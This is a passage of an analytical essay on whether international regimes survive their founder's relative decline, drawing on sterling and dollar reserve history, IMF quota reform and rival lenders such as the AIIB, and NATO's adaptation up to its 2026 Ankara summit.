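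Central banks did not publish which currencies they held. Robert Triffin put sterling's share of foreign exchange reserves in 1928 at about 80% without explaining how he got the figure, and economists who built on his figures concluded that the dollar overtook sterling only after the Second World War. Eichengreen and Flandreau checked the central banks' own ledgers and found that the dollar had taken the lead by about 1924–26. The sixteen countries in their sample held roughly three quarters of the world's foreign exchange reserves in 1929, and some 97% of those countries' holdings were in dollars and sterling.

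The date is less certain than the finding that the two currencies shared the role. It is based on a sample of nine countries that omits Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, which held only sterling. The Bank of France, the largest holder, still had slightly more sterling than dollars in 1928.

The dollar then lost its lead. When Britain devalued in 1931, the losses left the Bank of France technically bankrupt, and central banks sold dollars as well as pounds. Foreign exchange fell from 36% of total reserves in 1929–30 to 8% in 1932, with gold making up the rest. After the United States devalued in 1933, central banks that still held foreign exchange mostly preferred sterling, including some in Central Europe outside Britain's currency bloc. Measured from the 1870s, the dollar took about fifty years to become the leading reserve currency and more than seventy to secure that position.

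### The sterling area after 1945

At the end of 1945 Britain owed £3.7 billion in sterling abroad but had only £620 million in gold and dollar reserves. It owed much of the money to the sterling area, a group of mainly Commonwealth countries and colonies that fixed their currencies to the pound and kept their reserves in London. Britain could not have paid them if they had all asked for dollars.

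Avaro (2024), in *Zombie International Currency*, argues that only British pressure kept sterling in use as a reserve currency. From 1952 sterling made up less than 10% of the reserves of Western European countries, which Britain could not compel to hold it, but more than 60% of the sterling area's until 1967. Sterling's network effects were too weak in this period to retain users, so Britain threatened members that wanted to diversify with trade restrictions, exchange controls and frozen assets. After Iraq left the sterling area in 1959, sterling's share of its reserves fell from 82% to 37% within a year.

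Coercion probably explains less about later departures from sterling. In *Sterling's final farewell*, de Bromhead, Jordan and colleagues (2022) dated when each of 46 countries stopped pegging to sterling and cut its share of their foreign exchange decisively below half. The timing depended on trade and capital ties, the risk of losses and local politics, and they found no statistical evidence that large holders were trapped. They study departures after 1965, by which time British officials feared that threatening to expel members would only encourage them to leave.

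Britain devalued the pound from $4.03 to $2.80 in 1949 and to $2.40 in November 1967. A country that held only sterling lost 30% of the dollar value of its reserves the first time and 14% the second. The second devaluation set off a run on the pound by members of the sterling area. In 1968 the central banks of the main industrial countries, working through the Bank for International Settlements in Basle, offered Britain a $2 billion line of credit to cover its reserve losses. In return, they insisted that Britain negotiate agreements committing 34 countries to keep a minimum proportion of their reserves in sterling (Schenk 2010, *The Sterling Agreements of 1968*). Britain guaranteed the dollar value of 90% of those holdings.

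The run stopped. According to Newton, the accepted explanation for the central banks' generosity is that they feared what would follow if sterling, the junior reserve currency, collapsed, and the dollar was the obvious next target. Schenk's *The decline of Sterling* argues that the retreat took thirty years mainly for this reason, since other governments also had an interest in delaying it. *Managed decline* (de Bromhead, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that Britain planned sterling's retirement, and finds only "muddling through" in the archives. Whether or not Britain had a plan, by 1968 it needed other countries' money to keep even a shrinking role for its currency.

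### The dollar since the 1970s

The dollar made up very roughly four fifths of foreign exchange reserves in the mid-1970s and about half around 1990. Its share then recovered to nearly 71% in 2001, according to ProPakistani's *US Dollar's Share of Global Reserves Falls to 30-Year Low* (2026). At the end of June 2026 it was 56.7%, compared with 20.6% for the euro and 2.1% for the renminbi, according to the latest IMF data, reported in Berliner Zeitung's *Dedollarisierung ohne Ausverkauf* (2026). The fall since 2001 is large, but the recovery of the 1990s shows that such a fall can reverse.

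Small movements in these figures mean little. In 2025 the IMF changed its method and revised the series back to 2000, which raised the dollar's share for June 2025 from 56.3% to 57.1%. That difference is bigger than most of the quarterly movements that make headlines.

The dollar is further ahead in other uses. It was on one side of 89.2% of currency trades in April 2025, against 28.9% for the euro (shares total 200% because each trade involves two currencies). Roughly half of international payments by value and about three fifths of debt issued in foreign currencies are in dollars. Even in the European Union, more than half of imports from outside the bloc are invoiced in dollars, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *De-dollarisation*. The dollar's role is well out of proportion to the American share of world output.

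In 2005 the economists Menzie Chinn and Jeffrey Frankel asked whether the euro would overtake the dollar as the leading reserve currency. They estimated how central banks had chosen reserve currencies before the euro existed, and found that a currency's share of reserves in one year had a weight of about 0.9 in determining its share in the next. At that rate, half of any adjustment takes between six and seven years. They thought the outcome would depend on whether Britain and enough other EU members adopted the euro, and on whether American policy undermined confidence in the dollar. In some of their scenarios the euro took the lead around 2022, and in their 2008 update it could do so as early as 2015.

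The euro fell far short of the forecast, and its share in 2026 is only slightly above the 1999 starting figure of about 18%. Britain never adopted the euro and later left the EU, so the forecast failed partly because its conditions were not met. The euro area's debt crisis after 2009 also exposed a weakness that measures of economic size leave out. Investors who want a safe asset in euros have to choose among the bonds of governments with very different finances, and the European Council on Foreign Relations still lists safe euro-denominated debt among the things the bloc lacks.

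### Room for one currency or several

Charles Kindleberger and Paul Krugman, among others, used network effects to explain why one currency tends to dominate. The interwar ledgers are the best evidence against a strict version of this view, since two currencies shared the role and the lead changed twice in about ten years. Barry Eichengreen had already argued in *Sterling's Past, Dollar's Future* (2005) that currencies had often shared the role and that financial innovation would make sharing easier. He expected the dollar and the euro to do so, and called hopes that the renminbi could become a major international currency within 20 or even 40 years "highly premature". Twenty-one years later, the renminbi's share of reserves is still about 2%.

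Ragnar Nurkse pointed out in 1944 that when central banks can choose between two good reserve currencies, they can move from one to the other at the first sign of trouble. The shared system of the 1920s ended in a rush into gold, which supports his point, although the Depression would have strained any system. A second reserve currency limits an issuer's power by giving users an alternative, but it may also make the arrangement less stable.

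In *Stability or Upheaval*, Eichengreen, Chiţu and Mehl extended the data on reserves back to before the 1970s. They found that network effects appear to have weakened since the end of Bretton Woods, while inertia and the credibility of the issuer's policies have come to matter more. A central bank that holds dollars because other users do may switch to another currency once enough of them have, but inertia makes a bank keep what it held last year and change slowly whatever the others do. In the worked example, weaker network effects mean a lower w, so fewer users have to move together, but stronger inertia means each takes longer to move.

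These estimates favour a slow loss of share over a sudden collapse. Chatham House's *The dollar will decline, not fall* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the history of sterling, which declined slowly because so many people had a stake in its value. The comparison slightly overstates the dollar's security, since sterling's holders in the 1950s were also under British pressure to keep it, and the United States has no equivalent of the sterling area's exchange controls. But the US economy is much larger, relative to its rivals, than Britain's was by then.

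### Sanctions, tariffs and gold

In 2022 the United States, the EU and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Other governments could see that they might lose access to their own reserves in a political dispute. Gold in a country's own vaults protects against this, but euros offer little protection because most of the frozen assets were in Europe. Varghese reports in *US dollar loosens grip on central bank reserves worldwide* that by July 2026 gold had overtaken US Treasury securities in central banks' reserves. Part of that change reflects a higher gold price rather than new purchases. The IMF's currency shares exclude gold, so they overstate the dollar's share of total reserves.

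The tariffs that President Trump announced in 2025 also shook confidence in the dollar. It fell by more than 10% against a basket of major currencies in the first half of the year, its biggest drop since 1973. Its reported share of reserves fell from 57.8% to 56.3% in the second quarter, but the IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) attributes nearly all of this to exchange rates. If other currencies gain 6% on average against the dollar, the reserves held in them are worth more in dollars, and the dollar's share falls from 57.8% to 56.4% even if no one sells any dollars.

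In the second quarter of 2026, by contrast, central banks' euro holdings rose by nearly $100 billion, mainly through purchases, while their dollar holdings stayed at about $7.5 trillion. Members of the sterling area had also diversified by putting new reserves into other currencies, and had seldom converted the sterling they already held. One quarter is far too short to establish a trend, but a dominant currency could lose share in this way for years without a run.

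Reserves are also a shrinking part of what governments own abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), by Brad Setser and Alex Etra, points out that China's state banks now have almost as many foreign assets as its central bank, and that Japan's public pension fund has nearly $1 trillion in foreign assets. Reserve data exclude these assets, many of which are in dollars. Foreign holdings of Treasury securities ended 2025 at a record $9.2 trillion, though this is weak evidence of confidence because the American government is borrowing so much more each year.

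Doubts about American protection could matter more to the dollar than doubts about the American economy. *Mars or Mercury* (Eichengreen, Mehl and Chitu, 2017) estimates that a military alliance raises a currency's share of the partner's reserves by about 30 percentage points. The paper also calculates that if the United States withdrew from the world, its long-term interest rates could rise by as much as 0.8 percentage points, or $8 billion a year on every trillion dollars it borrows at those rates. The alliance estimate comes from 19 countries before the First World War, so it is only a rough guide to what Japan or Germany would do today.

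## IMF quota reform and the institutions built alongside it

Unlike a central bank moving gradually out of dollars, a government that wants more say in the IMF needs the other members to agree, and the United States can block the change. The Fund's voting rules are therefore a good test of how long a founder can keep its formal position after its share of the world economy has fallen.

### How quotas become votes

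Each member has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Ethiopia, for example, has 3,007 votes from its quota of SDR 300.7 million and 1,452 basic votes, which add up to the 4,459 reported in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). Basic votes are about 5.5% of all votes, so they help small members only slightly.

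A simple majority decides most IMF questions, including loans. Changing quotas, amending the Articles of Agreement or creating new SDRs takes 85% of the votes, so the United States, with 16.5%, can block these decisions alone. China has 6.1%, slightly less than Japan.

The American veto has survived partly because members raised the threshold for amendments. In the 1940s the United States had about a third of the votes, and amendments needed 80%. As its share approached 20%, members raised the requirement to 85% in the amended Articles of 1978. The United States now has about half of its original voting share but can still block amendments.

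Members agreed in 2008 on a formula to guide the size of quotas. It combines each country's share of four world totals:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The GDP figure is 60% output at market exchange rates and 40% output at purchasing power parity. Openness measures a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a rough sign of how badly it might need a loan. The exponent of 0.95 favours small members because it raises a share of 20% by about 8% and a share of 0.1% by about 41%, before the Fund scales the results back to a total of 100%.

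Based on recent output figures, the GDP component of the quota formula alone would give the United States about 21% of quotas and China about 18%. The other components lower the US share because the United States trades little for its size and holds few reserves. In the Fund's recent calculations, the full formula gives the two countries nearly equal quotas.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
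| Quota share now | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| Share of votes now | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| Quota share by the formula alone | about 15% | about 14% |
| Resulting share of votes | about 14% | about 13% |

Because of the basic votes, a member needs about 15.8% of quotas to have 15% of the votes. The American quota share could fall by only 1.6 percentage points before the United States lost its veto, and applying the quota formula alone would reduce it by more. The veto would also disappear if the other members' quotas grew by a combined SDR 48 billion, or 10% of today's total quotas, while the American quota stayed the same. But changing quotas requires 85% of the votes, so the United States would have to approve any change that ended its veto.

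The other members cannot cut the American quota, because the Fund's Articles forbid changing any member's quota without its consent. Reforms therefore shift shares by giving some members larger increases than others. Holding the largest quota also matters symbolically, because the Articles place the Fund's headquarters in the country that has it. If China's quota became the largest, the Fund would have to leave Washington.

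### Fifteen years of delayed reforms

In December 2010 the Fund's governors completed the Fourteenth General Review of Quotas. They agreed to double quotas and to shift more than 6 percentage points of the total to fast-growing emerging and developing economies, which would raise China's share from 4.0% to 6.4%. They hoped to finish the reform by October 2012, but the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect on 26 January 2016.

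The American share of votes fell by only about 0.2 percentage points, because European countries and some oil exporters gave up most of the voting share that was transferred. Congress had delayed the reform for five years even though it hardly weakened the American position. In exchange for Congress's consent, the Fund repealed an exemption, created for Greece in 2010, that had let it make very large loans to countries whose debts might be unsustainable.

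The Fifteenth Review closed in February 2020 with no quota increase. The first Trump administration had argued that the Fund already had enough money. Members instead agreed to double the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), standing credit lines from about forty of them. Borrowing lets the Fund lend more without changing any member's votes.

Governors approved the Sixteenth Review in December 2023. It would raise every quota by 50%, taking the total from about SDR 476 billion to 715 billion, and leave every member's share unchanged. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters explain that the Fund's lending capacity of about $1 trillion would then come more from its own resources and less from borrowing through credit lines.

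The increase takes effect only when members holding 85% of total quotas have consented (IMF, 2025). The United States holds 17.4%, so the increase cannot take effect without its consent. The original consent period ran until 15 November 2024. The IMF extended it by six months in November 2024, May 2025 and November 2025. A fourth extension moved the deadline to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

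This time the Trump administration asked Congress to approve the quota reform. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that the United States would keep its veto and no other country would gain power relative to the rest. In April 2026 the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would agree within the year. On 14 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was still working to secure Congress's approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

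Congress almost certainly missed the 15 November deadline for approving the quota increase. In 2015 it approved an earlier increase as part of the annual spending laws, but this time the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its draft of the foreign operations bill only on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that none of the twelve spending bills had become law by 30 November. The Fund's executive board can extend the period again, so missing the deadline need not end the reform, but no member's increase can take effect without American consent.

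The US Congress is holding up the Sixteenth Review, and it has little reason to hurry because the Fund can keep lending in the meantime. Relative American decline explains this delay poorly, since the review would not take any votes from the United States and the administration favours it.

The administration's support is also uneven. Bessent skipped the Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok, and The Straits Times' *US snubs IMF, World Bank chiefs from Trump's G-20 leaders summit* (2026) reports that Washington did not invite Georgieva to its December summit. Yet even an administration that dislikes the Fund has a good reason to stay, because by leaving, the United States would lose its veto and give European Union members, who together have about a quarter of the votes, an even stronger one.

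### What the Diriyah principles settle

Brazil, among others, wants the Seventeenth Review to redistribute votes. Its finance minister asked for "concrete progress" in October 2025, but *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) reports that redistribution has stalled because the countries with more power don't want to give up power. In April 2026, the Fund's ministerial committee endorsed the Diriyah Guiding Principles, the members' attempt to agree on terms before they argue about numbers.

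The text, published by the IMF (2026), has eight principles. Future changes should make quota shares "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy" while protecting the shares of the poorest members. These changes should be gradual, and no country's share should change excessively in a single review. The Fund should stay mainly quota-based, choose its managing director on merit, and keep the present size and make-up of its executive board as the baseline for any reform. Members should also carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner". The United States was not doing this when it endorsed the principle.

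The principles set no date and no target for any country. Members agreed to work on a new formula but not on what should go into it, and they may also consider "other considerations deemed relevant by the membership", which could justify almost any result. The principles also don't specify which members should lose share. China's share is about 7.6 percentage points below what the formula would give it. If the United States gave up no more than the 1.6 points it can spare, closing that gap would take at least 6 points from other members, and the principles rule out taking them from the poorest.

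Even a successful reform could be very slow. China gained 2.4 percentage points in the Fourteenth Review. At that pace it would need four more reviews to close the gap, which would take about 20 years because the Fund normally holds one every five years.

Bessent's position could slow realignment further. He accepts that a realignment should reflect members' place in the world economy, using a new formula, but he wants future reviews to depend on whether the Fund needs more resources, and he thinks it has enough. Without an overall increase to distribute unequally, shares would in practice stay as they are. Some in Congress oppose the realignment itself. The US House of Representatives' *China Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that a committee sent to the full House in June, would direct the United States to oppose more voting power for China.

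### Reserve funds and banks outside the Bretton Woods institutions

States that can't get more votes can build parallel institutions. Asian governments began to do so in response to the financial crisis of 1997–98, during which many of them thought the IMF's conditions harsh and badly chosen. Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund in 1997, but the United States and the IMF opposed it, and China did not support it. In 2000 China, Japan, South Korea and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations settled for the Chiang Mai Initiative, a network of agreements to lend one another foreign currency in a crisis. They merged the agreements into a single contract in 2010.

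Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS group, signed two agreements in July 2014, while Congress was still holding up the Fourteenth Review. One set up the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, an emergency fund much like Chiang Mai's. The other created the New Development Bank in Shanghai, which lends mainly for infrastructure. China also led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in January 2016. Britain, Germany, France and Italy joined at the start despite American objections, while the United States and Japan stayed out.

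| | Members | Size | China's share of votes | Lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang Mai arrangement | 13 countries and Hong Kong | $240 billion promised | 28.4% with Hong Kong, the same as Japan | None |
| BRICS reserve arrangement | 5 | $100 billion promised | about 40% | None |
| New Development Bank | 5 founders and several later members | $100 billion authorised, about half subscribed | about 19%, the same as each other founder | about $40 billion approved by 2025 |
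| AIIB | about 110 | $100 billion, a fifth of it paid in | about 26.5% | over $60 billion approved by 2025 |

The founders of these institutions had different aims in dividing the votes. The five BRICS countries gave themselves equal shares in the New Development Bank, although China's economy was larger than the other four combined. In the AIIB, China took more than a quarter of the votes. Because the most important decisions need three quarters, China has a veto over them, like the one it has criticised the United States for holding in the IMF.

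Neither the Chiang Mai nor the BRICS emergency fund has ever made a loan. Their money stays in the members' own reserves until a member asks for it, and most of it is available only to a country that also has an IMF programme. Under the Chiang Mai arrangement, Thailand could borrow up to about $22.8 billion, but only 40% ($9.1 billion) without an IMF programme. The BRICS arrangement sets that share at 30%. Creditors wanted this link to the IMF because they did not want to judge a neighbour's economic policy or impose conditions on it themselves.

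When members of the newer institutions needed money, they borrowed elsewhere. South Korea used a $30 billion credit line from the US Federal Reserve in 2008, and South Africa borrowed $4.3 billion from the IMF in 2020. The IMF approved $40 billion for 18 countries in its 2026 financial year, according to WAM's *$40 billion in financing to 18 countries* (2026), while the New Development Bank took about a decade to approve as much.

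The two new banks lend, but they work within the existing system more than their origins suggest. The AIIB hired former World Bank staff to help write its rules, signed a co-financing agreement with the World Bank in 2016, and financed many of its first projects jointly with it. The AIIB now approves roughly a tenth as much financing each year as the World Bank. Both new banks raise money by selling bonds, largely in dollars, and need good credit ratings to borrow cheaply. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both put new business in Russia on hold, although Russia had helped found them.

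### Whether outside options speed up reform

In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that institutions redistribute power faster when their members have better outside options. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a rising state, and would be worth 14 with the votes it wants. If its best alternative is worth 6, the other members can ignore its complaints. If the alternative is worth 12, they have to give it at least half of what it wants or it will leave.

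Lipscy argues that the quality of these options depends on the kind of work an institution does. Development lending is easy to enter, so a country that wants a bridge can borrow from the World Bank, a regional bank or a foreign government. Emergency lending is harder to copy because the lender needs a very large pool of money, spread over countries that won't all be in trouble at once, and enough authority to make borrowers change their policies. He therefore expects the World Bank to adjust faster than the IMF.

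The comparison is a good one because the two organisations have nearly the same members and began with similar votes. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but reached joint second place in the IMF, with Germany, only in the early 1990s. A similar contrast appeared under the first Trump administration. In 2018 it supported a capital increase at the World Bank that raised China's shareholding from about 4.7% to 6%, but within two years it had blocked any increase at the IMF.

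But the World Bank also had more to offer in return. In the 2018 agreement it promised to lend less to better-off borrowers such as China, as Washington wanted. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026) reports that Bessent called the planned end of that lending "an important milestone". The Bank's reform may therefore have moved faster partly because of a deal over China's borrowing, and not only because of competition from other lenders.

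The Fourteenth Review is harder for Lipscy's theory to explain, because it shifted votes at the IMF when members still had poor alternatives for emergency lending. The Fund's need for money was probably one reason for the shift. During the financial crisis of 2008–09, its members wanted to expand its resources quickly, and China agreed to lend it up to $50 billion. Emerging economies had leverage because the Fund needed their contributions, whether or not they could credibly threaten to leave, but the emergency had passed by the Fifteenth Review.

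Large reserves are another outside option, and China has the largest in the world. China doesn't need the Fund's loans, but it can't use that independence to gain votes unless the other members would lose something if it left. Its central bank has also made emergency loans directly to other governments, which gives some borrowers an alternative to the IMF. These loans can also end up supporting the Fund, as they did in 2023, when Argentina used Chinese currency to make part of a payment it owed the IMF.

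### Contested multilateralism

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane place the new institutions in a wider pattern in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). The term describes a coalition using one multilateral institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. The coalition may move an issue to an existing body that suits it better, which they call regime shifting, or found a new one, which they call competitive regime creation. Morse and Keohane expect this when dissatisfied members can't get the reform they want from inside and have a credible alternative outside.

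In one example, Germany helped found the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009. The new agency's supporters thought that the International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. The International Energy Agency then gave more attention to renewables. The case shows that allies of the United States build rival institutions too, and that a challenge can change an old institution without replacing it.

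The theory explains the origins of the BRICS institutions well, because their founders had won an IMF quota reform in 2010 that the US Congress then delayed. It explains the AIIB somewhat less well. China also had savings to invest and construction firms looking for work abroad, so it might have wanted its own bank even with more votes at the IMF.

It is more doubtful whether the new bodies challenge the old rules. The New Development Bank does differ from the older institutions by giving its founders equal votes and lending partly in members' own currencies. But the AIIB adopted environmental and social standards similar to the World Bank's, partly to satisfy its European members. The two reserve funds make most of their lending conditional on an IMF programme, which strengthens the rule that the IMF decides what a borrower has to do.

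If the aim was to put pressure on the United States, the results are modest. The Obama administration warned Congress in 2015 that the delay in approving the Fourteenth Review was pushing other countries towards new institutions. Congress approved the review that December, six months after governments signed the AIIB's founding treaty. The timing suggests some influence, but the AIIB competes far more with the World Bank than with the IMF, and the approval was part of a large budget deal. All four bodies have operated since then, but neither of the IMF's later reviews has shifted any quota shares.

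The evidence of pressure is better in development lending. Japan announced a $110 billion plan for Asian infrastructure in May 2015, soon after the European governments decided to join the AIIB. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, in *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* (2023), find that developing countries that helped found the AIIB afterwards took on fewer World Bank infrastructure projects. The AIIB is therefore replacing some World Bank loans, even while the two banks cooperate on others.

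The two new funds at most supplement the IMF's emergency lending. Their members have promised $340 billion, compared with the IMF's $1 trillion, but part of that comes from the countries most likely to need help, so a crisis that hit several members at once would shrink the total. If the United States made the IMF unable to lend, the members of the new funds would have to rewrite their agreements before they could use most of the money.

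## NATO after the Soviet threat and under American doubt

Without American support, the other members of the IMF would need to find money and change the voting rules, while the other members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, would need to find soldiers, satellites and nuclear weapons. NATO has faced two tests since the Cold War. The first came in 1991, when its main enemy, the Soviet Union, disappeared while the United States stayed committed. In the second, since 2017 and above all in 2025 and 2026, the allies have doubted the American commitment while Russia has become a threat again.

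### The bargain of 1949

Twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. Under Article 5, they treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". A member can therefore decide that sending supplies is enough. The treaty also lets each country follow its own constitutional procedures, so Congress keeps its power to declare war. American negotiators needed the Senate's consent, so they insisted on this freedom, which is close to what Henry Cabot Lodge had demanded in 1919. The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13.

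This promise binds the allies only loosely, and they made it credible mainly through what they built afterwards. Wallander (2000) points out in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* that the treaty itself created only the North Atlantic Council, where governments decide by consensus. After North Korea attacked the South in 1950, the United States committed large forces to Europe, where an attacker would have to fight them. In 1951 the allies set up a joint headquarters, SHAPE, under an American general. West Germany joined in 1955 and agreed not to create a general staff, which in effect put its forces under the allied commander.

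The United States gave up much of its freedom to stay out of a European war, and it let smaller states block joint decisions. In return it gained bases near the Soviet Union, allied troops and lasting command of the joint forces. The Europeans gained protection from the Soviet Union, and Germany and its neighbors gained protection from each other. But members could still withdraw. France left the joint command in 1966 while staying in the alliance, and since 1969 any member has been able to leave the treaty on a year's notice.

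### The first test: an alliance without its enemy

Many realists thought a common enemy held NATO together, so they expected it to end with the Cold War. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War*, predicted that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would both dissolve if the Cold War was really over. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist, expected NATO to dwindle and eventually disappear. Instead, NATO intervened in Bosnia and Kosovo and in 1999 admitted three former members of the Warsaw Pact.

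The American political scientist Celeste Wallander attributed this to the rules, procedures and joint structures NATO had built during the Cold War. She called these assets and distinguished general ones, which suit many purposes, from specific ones, which suit only one. An aircraft carrier, for example, is a more general asset than a naval base because it can move to another region. NATO's nuclear strategy and its forces along the German border were specific to the Soviet threat. Its council, planning staffs and joint command were general. Other assets, such as multinational units and civilian control of the armed forces, were specific to the problem of mistrust among the allies.

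If she was right, NATO should have discarded what it had built to counter the Soviet Union and reused the rest. It largely did. During the 1990s the United States cut its forces in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and the European members cut theirs by more than 500,000. NATO reduced its nuclear weapons in Europe by 80% and its command headquarters from 65 to 20. But the force it sent to Bosnia worked through an existing NATO headquarters and used planning procedures from the Cold War.

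Some of these procedures were ordinary. Under the "silence procedure", NATO's secretary general circulates a proposal that passes unless a government objects, and governments are reluctant to be the one that objects. The allies had also spent decades making their equipment compatible. When NATO began exercises with former enemies in the 1990s, it had to share its technical standards so that both sides' fuel hoses and nozzles would fit together.

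Wallander's evidence comes partly from interviews with fifteen American officials who had worked on NATO's adaptation and so had some reason to think well of it. She concedes that NATO survived the first years after the Cold War through inertia and American determination. The alliance's general assets mattered mainly from about 1993, when the war in Bosnia gave the allies a new use for them.

McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, adds that the people who run organisations strongly want to keep them going. But he thinks NATO survives only as long as its members want it to, and that they want it to because the alliance is part of a much wider relationship between them. The Atlantic Council's *NATO Demise Redux* argues from sunk costs that starting again would waste decades of negotiation and might not produce anything better. The risk of ending up with nothing better is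 the stronger reason, as in Keohane's account of lock-in.

Waltz replied that NATO's bureaucracy could help sustain the alliance but that states decided its fate. NATO headquarters had 2,640 officials in 1993, most of whom presumably wanted to keep their jobs, but he thought the alliance survived because the United States wanted to keep its hold on European foreign and military policy. In 1991, for example, an American official wrote to the European allies warning them against forming independent positions on defence. Waltz said realists had understood the situation but underestimated "America's folly".

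He offered this explanation only after his prediction had failed, which weakens it. Wallander also objects that the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe grew in the 1990s without much American support. Neither of them defends its members with an army, though. NATO's procedures made joint action easier, but one of Wallander's own interviewees conceded that the Kosovo operation was 85% the US Air Force.

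The end of the Soviet threat removed NATO's main enemy but left the United States more dominant than before, so it only partly tests whether a regime can outlast its founder's dominance. If Waltz was right that NATO survived because the United States wanted it to, the alliance should fade when the United States no longer wants it.

### Alliances that did end

Comparing NATO with three other Cold War alliances gives some idea of what its structures contributed. The United States led the founding of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO). Britain led the Central Treaty Organization (CENTO) in the Middle East, with American support.

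| Alliance | Years | Joint command | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEATO | 1954–77 | None | Members closed it after the Vietnam War |
| CENTO | 1955–79 | None | Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left after Iran's revolution |
| Warsaw Pact | 1955–91 | Yes, under a Soviet commander | Members dissolved it as Soviet power collapsed |

SEATO and CENTO both ended while the Soviet Union was still a threat and the United States was still strong, so an enemy and a powerful sponsor are not enough to keep an alliance going. Their members had different enemies. Pakistan, which belonged to both, worried mostly about India, and it left SEATO after losing a war to India in 1971. Neither organisation had standing forces or a command that members could adapt to a new purpose. This fits Wallander's theory, but the United States may have built less in Asia and the Middle East because it cared less about those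 alliances.

SEATO also reverses the usual order in which the parts of a regime disappear, because the organisation closed while its founding treaty stayed in force. The United States still treats the treaty as a basis for its commitment to defend Thailand.

The Warsaw Pact had a joint command, common equipment and 36 years of practice, but these didn't hold it together once members were free to leave. The only country its forces invaded was Czechoslovakia, a member, in 1968. Military structures that others can reuse seem to help an alliance survive only if its members also want to stay. Four cases can't establish this as a rule, but the Warsaw Pact is strong evidence against explaining NATO's survival by its bureaucracy alone.

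### The second test: a founder that may not want the alliance

President Trump called NATO obsolete shortly before he took office in 2017, and at its 2018 summit he threatened that the United States would act on its own. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the threat NATO was built to meet. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, though both had long stayed out of military alliances.

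On his way to the summit in The Hague in June 2025, Trump told reporters that Article 5 had numerous definitions. At the summit, the allies reaffirmed the article and agreed to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, replacing the 2% target set in 2014. At least 3.5% is for armed forces and other core military needs, and up to 1.5% is for related items such as roads, bridges and protection against cyberattacks.

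The table shows how far the alliance has depended on the United States. The spending shares are approximate because they depend on exchange rates. The troop numbers for 1990 and 2000 come from Wallander, and the range for 2025 is based on El Cronista's *US troops are leaving Germany as Donald Trump meets Vladimir Putin*.

| | US share of allied military spending | US troops in Europe |
|---|---|---|
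| 1990 | about 61% | about 325,000 |
| 2000 | about 64% | about 100,000 |
| 2014 | about 70% | about 65,000 |
| 2025 | about 62% | 80,000–90,000 |

The American share of the alliance's military spending rose after the Cold War because the Europeans cut their budgets more than the United States did, and it has since fallen back to about its 1990 level. The figures overstate what the United States spends on Europe, since they include its forces in Asia and elsewhere. Even so, they show that the founder still dominates the alliance militarily. That might change if the allies spend the 3.5% of GDP they promised. At today's levels of output, European members and Canada would then spend roughly as much as the United States, provided it stayed near its present 3.2%.

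### Greenland and Ankara

In January 2026 Trump renewed his demand for Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. He announced tariffs on eight European allies that had sent soldiers there. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American attack on an ally would end NATO. On 21 January Trump ruled out using force, and he dropped the tariffs after he and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced a framework for an agreement on the Arctic.

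The alliance had no formal means of protecting Denmark from its strongest member. The council decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any joint response. Trump backed down, but there is little evidence that he did so because of NATO's rules. Rutte's work as a go-between suggests that the organisation was of some use, but falling share prices and European threats of trade retaliation probably mattered too. Charles Glaser expected binding to fail in high-stakes disputes of this kind.

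The allies met again in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) called their commitment to Article 5 "ironclad" and promised "a stronger Europe in a stronger NATO", but did not mention Greenland. European members and Canada increased their core defence spending by more than $139 billion in 2025, and they now finance most military aid to Ukraine. The allies pledged €70 billion for Ukraine in 2026 and at least as much in 2027.

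The Ankara summit declaration has six clauses, compared with nearly forty in the 2024 declaration, according to DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026). The allies put less in writing, and may have agreed on less. Gisclon's *Assessing Ankara* (2026) judged the summit a success "at least for now", partly because the alliance remained intact.

### Fewer American troops, and a law against leaving

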